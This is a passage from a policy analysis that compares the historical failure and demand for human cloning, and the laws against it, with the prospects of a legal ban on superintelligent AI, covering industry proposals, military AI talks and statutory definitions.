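The FDA's authority is also limited to questions such as safety and effectiveness. If someone proved that human cloning was safe, the agency would have to permit it, according to California Healthline's *FDA Authority to Restrict Cloning Debatable*. The restriction in the United States therefore rests on the danger of the procedure, so law and difficulty are not really separate explanations there.

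### How often cloning fails

Only 29 of the 277 cloned embryos in the experiment that produced Dolly developed far enough to be transferred into ewes, according to the National Academies' *Animal Reproductive Cloning Data Tables on Reproductive Cloning Efficiency and Defects*. The tables cover experiments up to August 2001 but omit any that produced no live animal, so they overstate cloning's reliability. Many clones also died soon after birth. In one sheep experiment from 2000, 14 lambs were born alive, but seven died within 30 hours and four more within the next 12 weeks.

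Monkeys, which are a better guide to humans, were harder to clone. Mitalipov's team reported in 2010 that it had put 67 cloned embryos into ten rhesus monkeys. Five became pregnant, but only one fetus developed a detectable heartbeat, and that pregnancy miscarried after 81 days, according to The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action*.

In January 2018 researchers in China announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method. They had used cells from a fetus. The figures in the first row below come from Axios' *Remember Dolly?* (2018). The second row comes from *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (2019), which describes using the same protocol to copy a living monkey. The last two rows are for rhesus monkeys and come from Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application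 in monkey somatic cell*.

| Experiment | Cloned embryos | Surrogates | Pregnant surrogates | Live births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaques, 2018 (fetal cells) | 79 | 21 | 6 | 2 |
| Macaques, 2019 (cells of a living monkey) | 325 | 65 | 16 | 5 |
| Rhesus monkeys, 2024, standard method | 484 | 96 | 22 | 1, which died within a day |
| Rhesus monkeys, 2024, new method | 113 made, 11 transferred | 7 | 2 | 1, healthy |

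The best standard result, from 2018, took about 40 embryos and ten surrogates for each baby. A human clinic that did equally well would have to persuade about ten women to carry clones for every child born, and two out of three pregnancies would fail. To copy a grown person, a clinic would need to use adult cells, and the 2018 team did much worse with cells from adult monkeys. *Cloning of Macaque Monkeys by Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer* (2018) reports that 22 pregnancies from those cells produced two babies, both of which soon died.

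The new method in the last row is a partial remedy. In an embryo about a week old, the outer layer of cells will form most of the placenta and an inner clump will become the body. Liao and colleagues found that cloned monkeys had abnormal placentas. They removed the inner clump from embryos made by ordinary fertilization and replaced it with the inner clump from cloned embryos. This produced one healthy male, who was still alive more than two years later. In humans, each attempt would use up an ordinary embryo. One success is also too few to give a reliable failure rate.

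Mitalipov's cloned human embryos of 2013 made cloning a person look closer than it was. His team needed only 15 eggs from one donor to produce one stem cell line and five from another donor to produce a second, according to Scientific American's *Patient-Specific Human Embryonic Stem Cells Created by Cloning*. Earlier, a South Korean team had used hundreds of eggs and then faked its results. But only about one in five of Mitalipov's cloned embryos reached the blastocyst stage, when scientists can take stem cells, compared with about half of IVF embryos.

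An embryo that grows well in a dish may have little chance of being born. Nearly half the cloned rhesus embryos that Liao and colleagues tested reached the blastocyst stage, but 484 transfers led to only one birth. Most of the fetuses died around the 40th day of pregnancy. Mitalipov had been trying to clone a monkey for more than a decade without success, and his colleague Masahito Tachibana said that their technique could not be used to clone a person.

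No one managed to clone any primate from a body cell until 2018. Before then, a fertility clinic that tried to clone a human would very probably have failed even if every government had allowed it to try. The bans therefore had little to prevent for about the first 21 of the nearly 30 years since the news of Dolly.

The failure rate is partly a result of restraint, however. Researchers learned to clone cattle by practicing on cattle, and 5% to 20% of attempts now lead to a live birth, compared with 1% to 3% for most mammals. Cattle may simply be easier to clone, but no one has been able to practice on women. If laws and professional rules had allowed it, human cloning might be less dangerous today, after many miscarriages and the births of many sick children.

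### Scientists and their funders

A clinic could have bought most of what it needed. Paul (2003), in *The Historical Development of Cloning Technology and the Role of Regulation*, points out that suppliers advertised online the most delicate instrument, a device for injecting material into cells, and that Clonaid appeared to own at least some of the equipment. Skilled people were much harder to get, for the reasons Karpf gives when explaining why rogue cloners failed.

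Funding rules also affected lawful research. Since the mid-1990s, Congress has barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, and Mitalipov had to keep a separate laboratory for work paid for by the National Institutes of Health. His human experiments took only a few months, but they came six years after he had derived stem cells from cloned monkey embryos. He said he spent most of those six years dealing with American regulations on embryo research. This is the clearest evidence that rules slowed human cloning of any kind, but these rules covered funding and embryo research and did not ban making a cloned child.

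Scientists also turned away from cloning because, by chance, they became able to make stem cells like those from cloned embryos out of ordinary skin. George Daley, a stem cell scientist in Boston, said in Science News' *Cloning produces human embryonic stem cells* that "virtually all of us" had switched from nuclear transfer to the new method. If that method had not worked, many more laboratories would have spent the following years getting better at making cloned human embryos, and someone might have been tempted to transfer one to a uterus.

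Doctors had little professional reason to try cloning a child. In *The Reproductive Technology Advances No One Asked For*, Loike and Kadish state the usual principle that researchers should develop a reproductive technique only if it offers a specific benefit for health or infertility. A doctor who accepts this principle will refuse to clone a child even where it is legal. But the principle rules out cloning only while it has no accepted medical use, so doctors' restraint depends on a lack of demand as well as on their ethics.

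### How many people wanted a clone

The people selling cloning gave the highest estimates of demand. In August 2001, around the time of a scientific meeting in Washington, Boisselier said there was a "huge demand" for it, according to California Healthline's *Scientists Tell NAS They Will Proceed with Human Cloning*. BioCentury's *Human cloning efforts unveiled* reports that Zavos and his Italian partner, Severino Antinori, said at the meeting that they would clone babies for 200 infertile couples. Even if all 200 couples existed, they would be very few compared with the millions who have used IVF.

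Most people who might benefit from cloning have a safer option. An infertile couple can use donated sperm or eggs. A couple who both carry the gene for Tay-Sachs, a fatal inherited disease, could avoid having a child with the disease by cloning one of themselves, but they could also have doctors test their embryos and transfer a healthy one. Bereaved parents like the Hunts have no such alternative.

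These figures don't show how many people would want a clone if the procedure were safe, because no one has ever offered a safe one. Low demand may partly result from the failure rate. One way to learn more is to look at other procedures that governments have restricted and a small private clinic can provide, but that more people want or doctors find easier.

### Sex selection and stem cell treatments

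India has forbidden doctors to tell parents the sex of a fetus since 1996, when a 1994 law took effect. In 2003 it extended the law to methods of choosing a child's sex before pregnancy. China also forbids fetal sex testing without a medical reason. Many parents in both countries wanted sons, and doctors broke the rules on a very large scale. In India, the number of girls under seven for every 1,000 boys fell from 927 in 2001 to about 919 in 2011. In China, the 2010 census implied about 118 newborn boys for every 100 girls, compared with about 106 without sex selection. Roughly one expected girl in ten was therefore missing from the count, though parents had hidden some of these girls from officials to get around limits on family size.

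Sex selection is also much easier than cloning, which weakens this evidence that the cloning bans held because few people wanted clones. An ultrasound scan takes minutes, the machine has many innocent uses, and a doctor can reveal the result with a nod. Abortion was legal in both countries, so the crime was telling parents the sex of the fetus between two ordinary medical procedures. A cloning clinic needs months of unusual work by several specialists. China's limits on births also gave parents a stronger reason to make sure that a permitted child was a boy.

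Unproven stem cell treatments are a useful comparison because the FDA is responsible for them too. Companies generally need its approval to sell a treatment made from processed human cells, but the bioethicist Leigh Turner counted 1,480 American businesses selling unapproved stem cell treatments in 2021, for conditions ranging from sore knees to Parkinson's disease. In 2015 three women lost most or all of their sight after a Florida clinic injected their eyes with cells from their own fat. The FDA won a court order against the company in 2019, after the industry had spread across the country.

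The agency that stopped Clonaid's one laboratory failed for years to control the stem cell trade, which had many customers. Demand is a large part of the reason, since a regulator can watch one laboratory much more easily than a thousand businesses. But many of the stem cell companies also argued that they didn't need approval because they were only returning a patient's own cells, an argument no cloner could use. They could also sell treatments that didn't work, because a patient with a sore knee may feel better after any injection. A customer who pays for a clone expects a baby, and a DNA test can show whether that baby is a clone.

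### Mitochondrial replacement and He Jiankui

In the next two cases, doctors went ahead with the procedure even though few patients wanted it, so these cases are a better test of whether low demand was enough to prevent cloning.

Mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, have a little DNA of their own. A child inherits this DNA from the mother, and faults in it can cause fatal disease. In mitochondrial replacement, doctors move the mother's nuclear DNA into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria. This resembles nuclear transfer, but the DNA comes from the mother's egg and a sperm still fertilizes the egg that receives it, so the child is not a clone.

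Since December 2015, Congress has prevented the FDA from considering applications to start a pregnancy with a genetically altered embryo, which in effect forbids the procedure in the United States. John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, and his team created such an embryo in New York for a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to a mitochondrial disease. They transferred it in Mexico, and a boy was born in April 2016. In 2017, the FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the technique. By then, a clinic in Kyiv was using a related method for infertile women. Britain licenses the procedure, and doctors there had reported eight births by July 2025.

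Zhang's case shows that one determined doctor and one couple can be enough to get around a national restriction. Zavos and Antinori claimed to have 200 couples, but no clone was born. The most important difference is probably that mitochondrial replacement works much better than cloning. *Mitochondrial DNA Replacement Techniques to Prevent Human Mitochondrial Diseases* reports that when Tachibana, who later worked on Mitalipov's cloned embryos, tried it on human eggs, 43% reached the blastocyst stage. That is twice the figure for cloned human embryos, and mitochondrial replacement doesn't lead to the heavy pregnancy losses seen in cloned animals. The parents also had a sympathetic reason, and Britain's approval made it harder to regard the procedure as monstrous.

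He Jiankui, a scientist at a university in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that he had helped create the first gene-edited babies, twin girls. He had altered their embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third gene-edited child was born in 2019. Chinese health ministry rules from 2003 forbade fertility clinics to alter the genes of embryos for reproduction, but no criminal law specifically banned it. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally, and found that he had forged ethics documents.

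Demand from parents had little to do with He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment. He recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV, and one couple dropped out. Washing the sperm was already a safe way to prevent the father from infecting the child, so the couples did not need gene editing to have healthy children. The main motive was apparently his own ambition. Professional disapproval did not stop him either, although most of his colleagues worldwide thought such an experiment premature and condemned it as soon as they heard of it.

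He Jiankui's case counts against the idea that low demand or professional norms alone can explain the absence of clones, because he went ahead with gene editing despite both. It fits better with difficulty as the main explanation. Injecting a gene editor into a fertilized egg adds one fairly simple step to IVF, and most such embryos can still develop. To clone a person, he would have had to accept a long series of failed pregnancies, which are hard to keep secret and would have made it much harder to present the result as a triumph.

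A defender of bans can reply that China had only a weak rule, and that a legal threat of prison might have deterred He Jiankui. Gene editing was also more respectable than cloning. In 2017 a committee of the American national academies had said that trials in embryos might one day be acceptable under strict conditions, and He Jiankui cited that report in his defense. Since March 2021 it has been a crime in China to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. China's scientists are the best at cloning monkeys, but the country had no specific criminal penalty for cloning a person until three years after the first cloned monkeys were born, and no one is known to have tried.

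The time techniques took to move from monkeys to people is some evidence that the bans worked. Tachibana reported success with mitochondrial replacement in monkeys in 2009, and Zhang's patient gave birth seven years later. Scientists produced the first gene-edited monkeys in 2014, four years before He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies. Almost nine years after the first monkeys were cloned from body cells, there is still no verified human clone. Cloning's much higher failure rate could explain the longer wait, but stricter laws and stronger disapproval could also have contributed.

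All these comparisons rely on breaches that became known. Sex selection shows up in a census, and Zhang and He announced their work because they wanted recognition. A rich client who had a clone made would have good reason to keep it secret, as would the doctors. Such a birth is unlikely because it would probably require many surrogates, but the lack of a verified clone does not rule it out.

### A startup and its "brainless clones"

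Interest in cloned human bodies has recently returned. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that John Schloendorn, founder of the Californian startup R3 Bio, had pitched "brainless clones" as backup bodies. A clone would have only enough of a brain to stay alive, and a client could take a kidney or liver from it. Schloendorn had also speculated about moving an aging client's brain into a younger clone, according to the excerpt published by the Center for Genetics and Society.

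R3 Bio denies that it ever intended to create human clones. According to Tangermann's *A Startup Has Been Quietly Pitching Cloned Human Bodies*, the company says its founder never made any statement about surrogates carrying such clones, though his cofounder, Alice Gilman, said the team "reserves the right to hold hypothetical futuristic discussions". Evidence against the denial includes a 2023 letter to stakeholders, signed by Schloendorn, that discussed "body replacement cloning", according to Silicon Canals' *Silicon Valley startup backed by Tim Draper pitches growing brainless human clones*.

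R3 Bio does say openly that it wants to grow monkey "organ sacks", which would contain the usual organs but no brain, to replace laboratory animals. Gilman told Wired (*A Billionaire-Backed Startup Wants to Grow 'Organ Sacks' to Replace Animal Testing*, 2026) that the long-term goal is to make human versions as a source of organs. The company's investors include the billionaire Tim Draper. Its founder has reportedly wanted to use cloning to make something close to a human body without a brain, but there is no evidence that anyone at the company has tried.

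Other recent news that sounds like human cloning involves stem cells. In July 2026 the longevity entrepreneur Bryan Johnson said he had cloned himself "as a newborn", but some of his cells had been turned into stem cells (Landymore, 2026, *Bryan Johnson Says He's Cloned Himself "As a Newborn"*). *Ethically Sourced "Spare" Human Bodies Could Revolutionize Medicine* (Charlesworth, Greely and Nakauchi, 2025) discusses using stem cells to make "bodyoids", bodies that could never be conscious.

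Spare organs could attract far more customers than cloned children did, since many people die waiting for a transplant. The bans would then face a kind of pressure they have never faced before. The technical barriers remain for now. Jose Cibelli, who tried to clone human embryos for stem cells in the early 2000s, told MIT Technology Review that artificial wombs don't exist, so a company would have to persuade a woman to carry a fetus that was certain to be abnormal. He added that it would be illegal. R3 Bio's emphatic denial suggests that a link with human cloning can still damage a company, though it doesn't show whether the company fears the law or public opinion more.

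### What the absence of clones can prove

A calculation with Bayes' rule, the formula for how far evidence should change a belief, shows how much to conclude from the record. The numbers are illustrative. Someone might begin by giving equal odds to the hypothesis that the bans are strong enough to stop everyone who would otherwise have cloned a child and the hypothesis that they make no difference.

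If the first hypothesis is true, the chance of seeing no clones is 100%. If the second is true, it is the chance that no one would have produced a clone anyway, which can be called q. After seeing no clones, the probability that the bans work is:

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × q) = 1 ÷ (1 + q)

Suppose someone starts with a 50% estimate that the bans work. If there was a 90% chance of no clones even without bans, the absence of clones raises that estimate to only 53%, so it is almost no evidence that the bans work. If the chance was only 20%, because many capable people were eager to clone and the technique was reliable, the estimate rises to 83%.

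For cloning, q, the probability that no clone would have been born if the bans didn't work, was probably very high until 2018 and somewhat lower since. If it was 95% for the first period and 70% for the second, it is about 67% for the two together, which raises the probability that the bans work from 50% to 60%. Only about one of those ten percentage points comes from the first 21 years. Someone who thinks clinics could have cloned a child soon after the first monkeys were cloned would use a lower figure for the second period, and so would find it more likely that the bans work.

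The calculation would be the same if the first hypothesis were that scientists' disapproval, rather than the law, had stopped the cloners. The absence of clones therefore can't show whether people who want to restrict AI should focus on passing laws or on persuading researchers to refuse the work.

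## How much demand is there for what an AI ban would forbid?

The number of people who use AI, now more than a billion, isn't directly comparable to the 200 couples who Zavos and Antinori claimed wanted a cloned baby, because a ban on superintelligence could leave people with the chatbots they already have. It makes more sense to measure demand separately for AI that can do almost any task, AI that does AI research, and particular uses of AI.

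### General-purpose AI

OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million users a week. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026), a review of recent AI forecasts, puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Annualized revenue is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. Forecasters with strong track records had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. The two companies' revenue was nearly 3,000 times the $36 million a year that Mantzarlis estimated for nudification websites.

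Investment is larger still. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors they planned a combined half a trillion dollars or so of capital spending that year, much of it on data centers and chips for AI.

Revenue reflects demand for today's models, which isn't quite the same as demand for superintelligence. A customer who uses a chatbot to write emails may not care whether anyone builds something smarter. But companies keep paying for better models because those can take over more of their work, and the Sanders-Casar bill would forbid even AI that only matches people across a broad range of tasks. Much of the money invested in AI is a bet on that kind of system.

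Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimated what it might be worth. In one of their models, the economy invests part of its income in AI workers, and their output pays for more AI workers. The model uses a common estimate that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At 2023 prices, the hardware to do that much computation cost about $15,000. World output would then grow by more than 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate, if:

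cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

Here, s is the share of income that people save and invest. At $15,000 per AI worker, s has to be at least 20%, which is not unusual in rich countries. But if a brain performs ten times as many operations as assumed, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and people would have to invest everything they earned. Cheaper chips would make the condition easier to meet, while the cost of robots, which the model leaves out, would make it harder.

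Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about an even chance of widespread automation and growth this fast by 2100. They think regulation is unlikely to prevent the growth, since AI could give a country enormous wealth and a military advantage. So they expect attempts to restrict it to go more like nuclear arms control, which has not stopped the weapons from spreading, than like the regulation of nuclear power. As co-founders of Mechanize, both now have a financial interest in automation. Their forecast could easily be wrong, but companies and governments act on expected gains, and no one expected gains this large from cloning people.

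The US government expects to gain from AI. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal talks on military AI. The United States voted against the talks, saying it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects the vote with President Trump's call for the US to win a "race" for global dominance in AI.

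### Automated AI research

A ban might also forbid recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same. Demand for this comes mostly from a few companies. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. In October 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an AI that could work like a research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028.

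Companies want AI that can do research partly because experiments use a lot of expensive computing power. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 human experts on eight open-ended research tasks. The model chose the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent ran them. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each task, so a laboratory could get the same results with less than half the computation. Eight tasks are a small sample of what researchers do, but this kind of efficiency had been doubling about every three months, which gives companies a strong reason not to fall behind.

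*Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026) says that AI could conceivably bring many advances in quick succession in the first stage of training, as soon as 2027. A company that had those advances to itself could pull far ahead of its competitors.

An activity can be hard to ban even if it has few customers or practitioners. The few people who tried to clone humans had little money and worked on the fringes of science. Only a few companies are automating AI research too, but they are rich and employ many of the best people in the field.

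But some of this demand comes from competition and might shrink if a ban applied to everyone. A laboratory may automate its research mainly because it expects its rivals to do so. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Many of them presumably use AI in their own research. A couple who wanted a clone were not competing with other couples, so they had no such reason to change their minds if others agreed not to have one.

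### What the biotechnology industry gave up

The American biotechnology industry opposed cloning babies. Early in 2001 its main trade group, the Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO), urged President Bush to continue the voluntary moratorium on reproductive cloning that Clinton had requested in 1997. BIO later supported Senate bills that would have made reproductive cloning a crime and left research cloning legal.

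The Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO) opposed reproductive cloning but fought broader bans. It lobbied against a 1998 Senate bill that would have stopped much embryo research, and the bill's supporters got only 42 of the 60 votes they needed to bring it to the floor. In 2001 Thomas Okarma presented BIO's position in Congress, opposing a bill that would have outlawed research cloning along with reproductive cloning. Okarma ran Geron, which in 1999 had bought the firm set up to commercialize nuclear transfer, the technique used to clone Dolly the sheep. Geron wanted to use the technique to make cells for treating disease, so it had nothing to lose from a ban on cloned babies. It may have gained from one, because a scandal over a cloned baby could have turned the public against the research it wanted to do.

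Because of the industry's support, legislators who wanted to ban only the cloning of babies faced almost no organized opposition from business, but no federal law resulted.

### What AI companies have offered to give up

In November 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies proposed limits on their own industry. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

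On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

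| Proposal | What companies would give up | What they would keep |
|---|---|---|
| BIO on cloning | Cloned babies, which they weren't selling | Research cloning and the cloning of animals |
| Amodei on AI | Two or three months' use of a much stronger model in research, and any training the government blocked | Their current products, and automated research after the wait |
| Altman and Brockman on AI | Models above the agreed limit, until they had adequate safeguards | Everything below the limit, and a way to pass it |

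David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that an industry was shaping the rules for its own benefit. Large companies can afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than new competitors can, and Anthropic would keep selling its models. Amodei's support is therefore not proof that the rules are strict enough.

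But the waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest. It would restrict something Anthropic already does and values, and it would affect the company with the strongest model most. If research efficiency keeps doubling every three months, a company that waited 60 to 90 days would lose most of one doubling in its own research while rivals not covered by the law caught up. BIO never offered to give up anything comparable.

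How much a company would give up under Altman and Brockman's proposal would depend on where the laboratories set the limits. The company would give up nothing if the limit were far above anything it expected to build soon.

Neither plan forbids superintelligence permanently. BIO could support an outright ban on cloned babies because its members made their money elsewhere. AI companies have so far offered to build more capable systems later, or under supervision, which suggests they still want to build them.

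### Nuclear launch and autonomous weapons

Government demand is easiest to see in military uses of AI. On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022.

Leaders have little to gain from letting a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. A machine could ensure retaliation if an attack killed everyone with the authority to order it, but it could also start a nuclear war over a false alarm. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how Soviet designers considered a fully automatic retaliation system in the 1980s. Although the Soviet government badly feared a surprise attack, it instead built a system called Perimeter that left the final decision to a few officers in a deep bunker.

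Governments are much less willing to accept limits on AI elsewhere in their nuclear forces. On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a resolution demanding human control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons and carry communications about them. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but no country with nuclear weapons voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*.

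This doesn't mean that any of them wants AI to start a nuclear war. The resolution covered much more than the decision to launch, and the United States objected to UN rules on AI generally. But the agreement in Lima was only a statement, with no inspections, and left both countries free to use AI for tasks such as analyzing attack warnings.

Once someone activates them, autonomous weapons can find, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Armies have strong reasons to want them. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and a drone that can finish an attack by itself is much harder to stop. One person could also oversee many such drones.

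*UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports growing deployment of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa. But *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, 2026) cites activists who say that armies have used drones able to choose their own targets in a few cases, but not yet widely. Many military drones still have a human pilot, so a count of drones would overstate how many autonomous weapons are in use.

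Most governments support rules on autonomous weapons. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, for a resolution that encouraged work toward future negotiations. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. In October 2026 a new resolution was supported by 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

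The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. A group of government experts has been discussing the issue since 2017. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes long arguments over which weapons the talks should cover. For example, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal", while most states wanted to include weapons that only injure people or damage property. Bruun and colleagues think such disputes reflect each country's interest in keeping certain weapons outside any future rules.

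On September 5, 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on November 16. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations, and midway through the week 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

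*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how that support failed to produce a commitment to negotiate binding rules. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Supporters gradually weakened it to win over Russia and the United States, and by 2:00 on Saturday morning the text no longer said whether the result would be binding. Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 both had been removed.

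The conference ended on November 21 with an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, so the convention's members will keep talking for two more years but have not promised a treaty. ICRC (2026), the Red Cross organization that promotes the laws of war, regretted that the members had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

People fear both AI control of nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons, but governments have agreed to restrict only the first, which they didn't want. Low demand probably explains much of the difference. However, Biden and Xi only had to agree with each other on one sentence, while the diplomats in Geneva wanted many countries to accept a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Such a treaty would be harder to reach even for a weapon of little use.

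### Why some weapons bans hold

Blinding laser weapons are a fairer comparison. In October 1995 the members of the same convention adopted a protocol against lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. They had to reach consensus then too, and the United States and Russia agreed. A Chinese state company was already offering such a laser for sale, so there was some demand. But armies lost little by agreeing, because they could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and had many other ways to disable enemy soldiers. Relations between the major powers were also much better in 1995, which must have made an agreement easier.

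Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, compares many weapons bans in *Army of None* (2018). He thinks their success depends mainly on how horrible people find the weapon, how useful it is to armies, and how many countries have to cooperate. A ban is likely to hold if the weapon is horrible and not very useful, but it will probably fail if the weapon gives an army a decisive advantage, however much people hate it. The medieval Church condemned the crossbow, for example, but armies kept using it because it could pierce armor.

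The cloning bans had a similar advantage, since a government that gave up cloned babies lost nothing it needed. Scharre's account suggests that campaigners could win a ban on superintelligence if governments came to see it as useless or dangerous to its owner. Tegmark's "suicide race" argument is meant to persuade them of that. At present, though, the United States treats AI as a source of power. Scharre's third condition helps only a little, because although few countries can train the most advanced models, the two that matter most, the United States and China, are rivals.

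### What almost no one wants

Giving AI the final decision to launch nuclear weapons is probably the closest match to human cloning. Only nine governments could do it, and none is known to want to. As with cloning, a ban would still allow most of the related technology that people want.

As with human cloning, few people want to use AI to make biological or chemical weapons, but demand is less reliably low. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons program after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed people with nerve gas in 1994 and 1995. One successful attack could kill far more people than a single illegal cloning could harm. Low demand would make a ban popular, but the ban would still need reliable enforcement.

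Both examples are uses of AI, and a general capability that is as unwanted is hard to find. Customers pay for AI that can do more kinds of work, laboratories want AI that can do research, and armies want weapons that need less human help. The Sanders-Casar bill also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and almost no one would buy a system for that purpose. But a company could build one unintentionally, because the planning, persuasion and programming skills it would need are also useful in ordinary work.

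## Can the forbidden capability be defined and separated?

A company could unintentionally build an AI able to disempower humanity, so a law against such systems has to specify what developers must avoid. Cloning laws were easier to write because they could forbid an act by a doctor, but Britain still got its first attempt wrong.

### How British law defined cloning

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 made it a crime to create or keep a human embryo in a laboratory without a license. It defined an embryo as a live human embryo "where fertilisation is complete". Parliament also forbade the cloning technique it knew of, replacing the nucleus of a cell in an embryo. The scientists who later made Dolly replaced the nucleus of an egg, and no sperm fertilized it.

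In 2001 Bruno Quintavalle of the ProLife Alliance, a British anti-abortion group, asked the High Court to rule that the Act did not cover cloned embryos. He opposed cloning, and he wanted this ruling because the government planned to license research cloning under the Act. If the Act didn't apply, ministers would have to go back to Parliament. On November 15 the judge agreed with Quintavalle, which temporarily left Britain with no statute to stop anyone from trying to clone a baby.

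The government got the Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001 through Parliament in less than three weeks. The Act made it an offense, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place "in a woman a human embryo which has been created otherwise than by fertilisation". It had only two short sections, and the second dealt with its title and where it applied.

Ministers also appealed against the ruling and won, first in the Court of Appeal in January 2002 and then in the House of Lords, at the time Britain's highest court, in March 2003. Lord Bingham, the senior judge, reasoned that Parliament had wanted to regulate all live human embryos in laboratories and had mentioned fertilization only because it knew of no other way to make them. He gave the example that judges can't apply a law about dogs to cats, but can apply it to an animal that people didn't regard as a dog when Parliament passed the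 law but do now. The judges also held that the old ban on replacing an embryo's nucleus did not forbid Dolly's method, because that method replaces the nucleus of an egg, which is not an embryo. The authorities could therefore license research cloning, which Quintavalle had been trying to prevent.

The judges could repair the 1990 definition because its purpose was fairly clear. American courts might not do the same for a law against superintelligence, because its supporters want it for very different reasons and the courts traditionally read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favor.

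Laws that name a technique also go out of date. In 2009 Chinese researchers produced live mice without nuclear transfer, using skin cells they had turned back into something like embryonic cells. The following year the physician Bernard Lo and colleagues proposed a ban that would cover any technique. As the Center for Genetics and Society summarizes it, the ban would prohibit implanting in a human or animal womb any entity that could develop into a complete organism and is nearly identical genetically to a person who exists or has existed. It would stay in force until there was persuasive evidence of safety and society agreed that cloning was acceptable, and it could not lapse merely because legislators failed to renew it.

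Britain went further and stopped trying to describe clones. Since 2009 its law has listed which embryos a doctor may place in a woman, and placing any other embryo is a crime. A permitted embryo comes from an ordinary egg and sperm, with unaltered DNA and no added cells. Parliament has to amend the list whenever it wants to allow something new, as it did for mitochondrial replacement in 2015, but the list is short because ordinary embryos are all made the same way. Nobody could write such a list for AI, since there is no ordinary AI model that everyone agrees is safe.

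### What the superintelligence bill forbids

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, now numbered S. 5493, forbids a kind of system instead of an action. Its definition of that system narrowed during September 2026. The summary Sanders and Casar published on September 3 covered AI that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the text they introduced on September 23 covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An AI that only equaled people would no longer count as superintelligence, although it would probably be illegal for another reason.

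Politicians don't agree on what "superintelligence" means. That same week, President Trump said he would call AI in general "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

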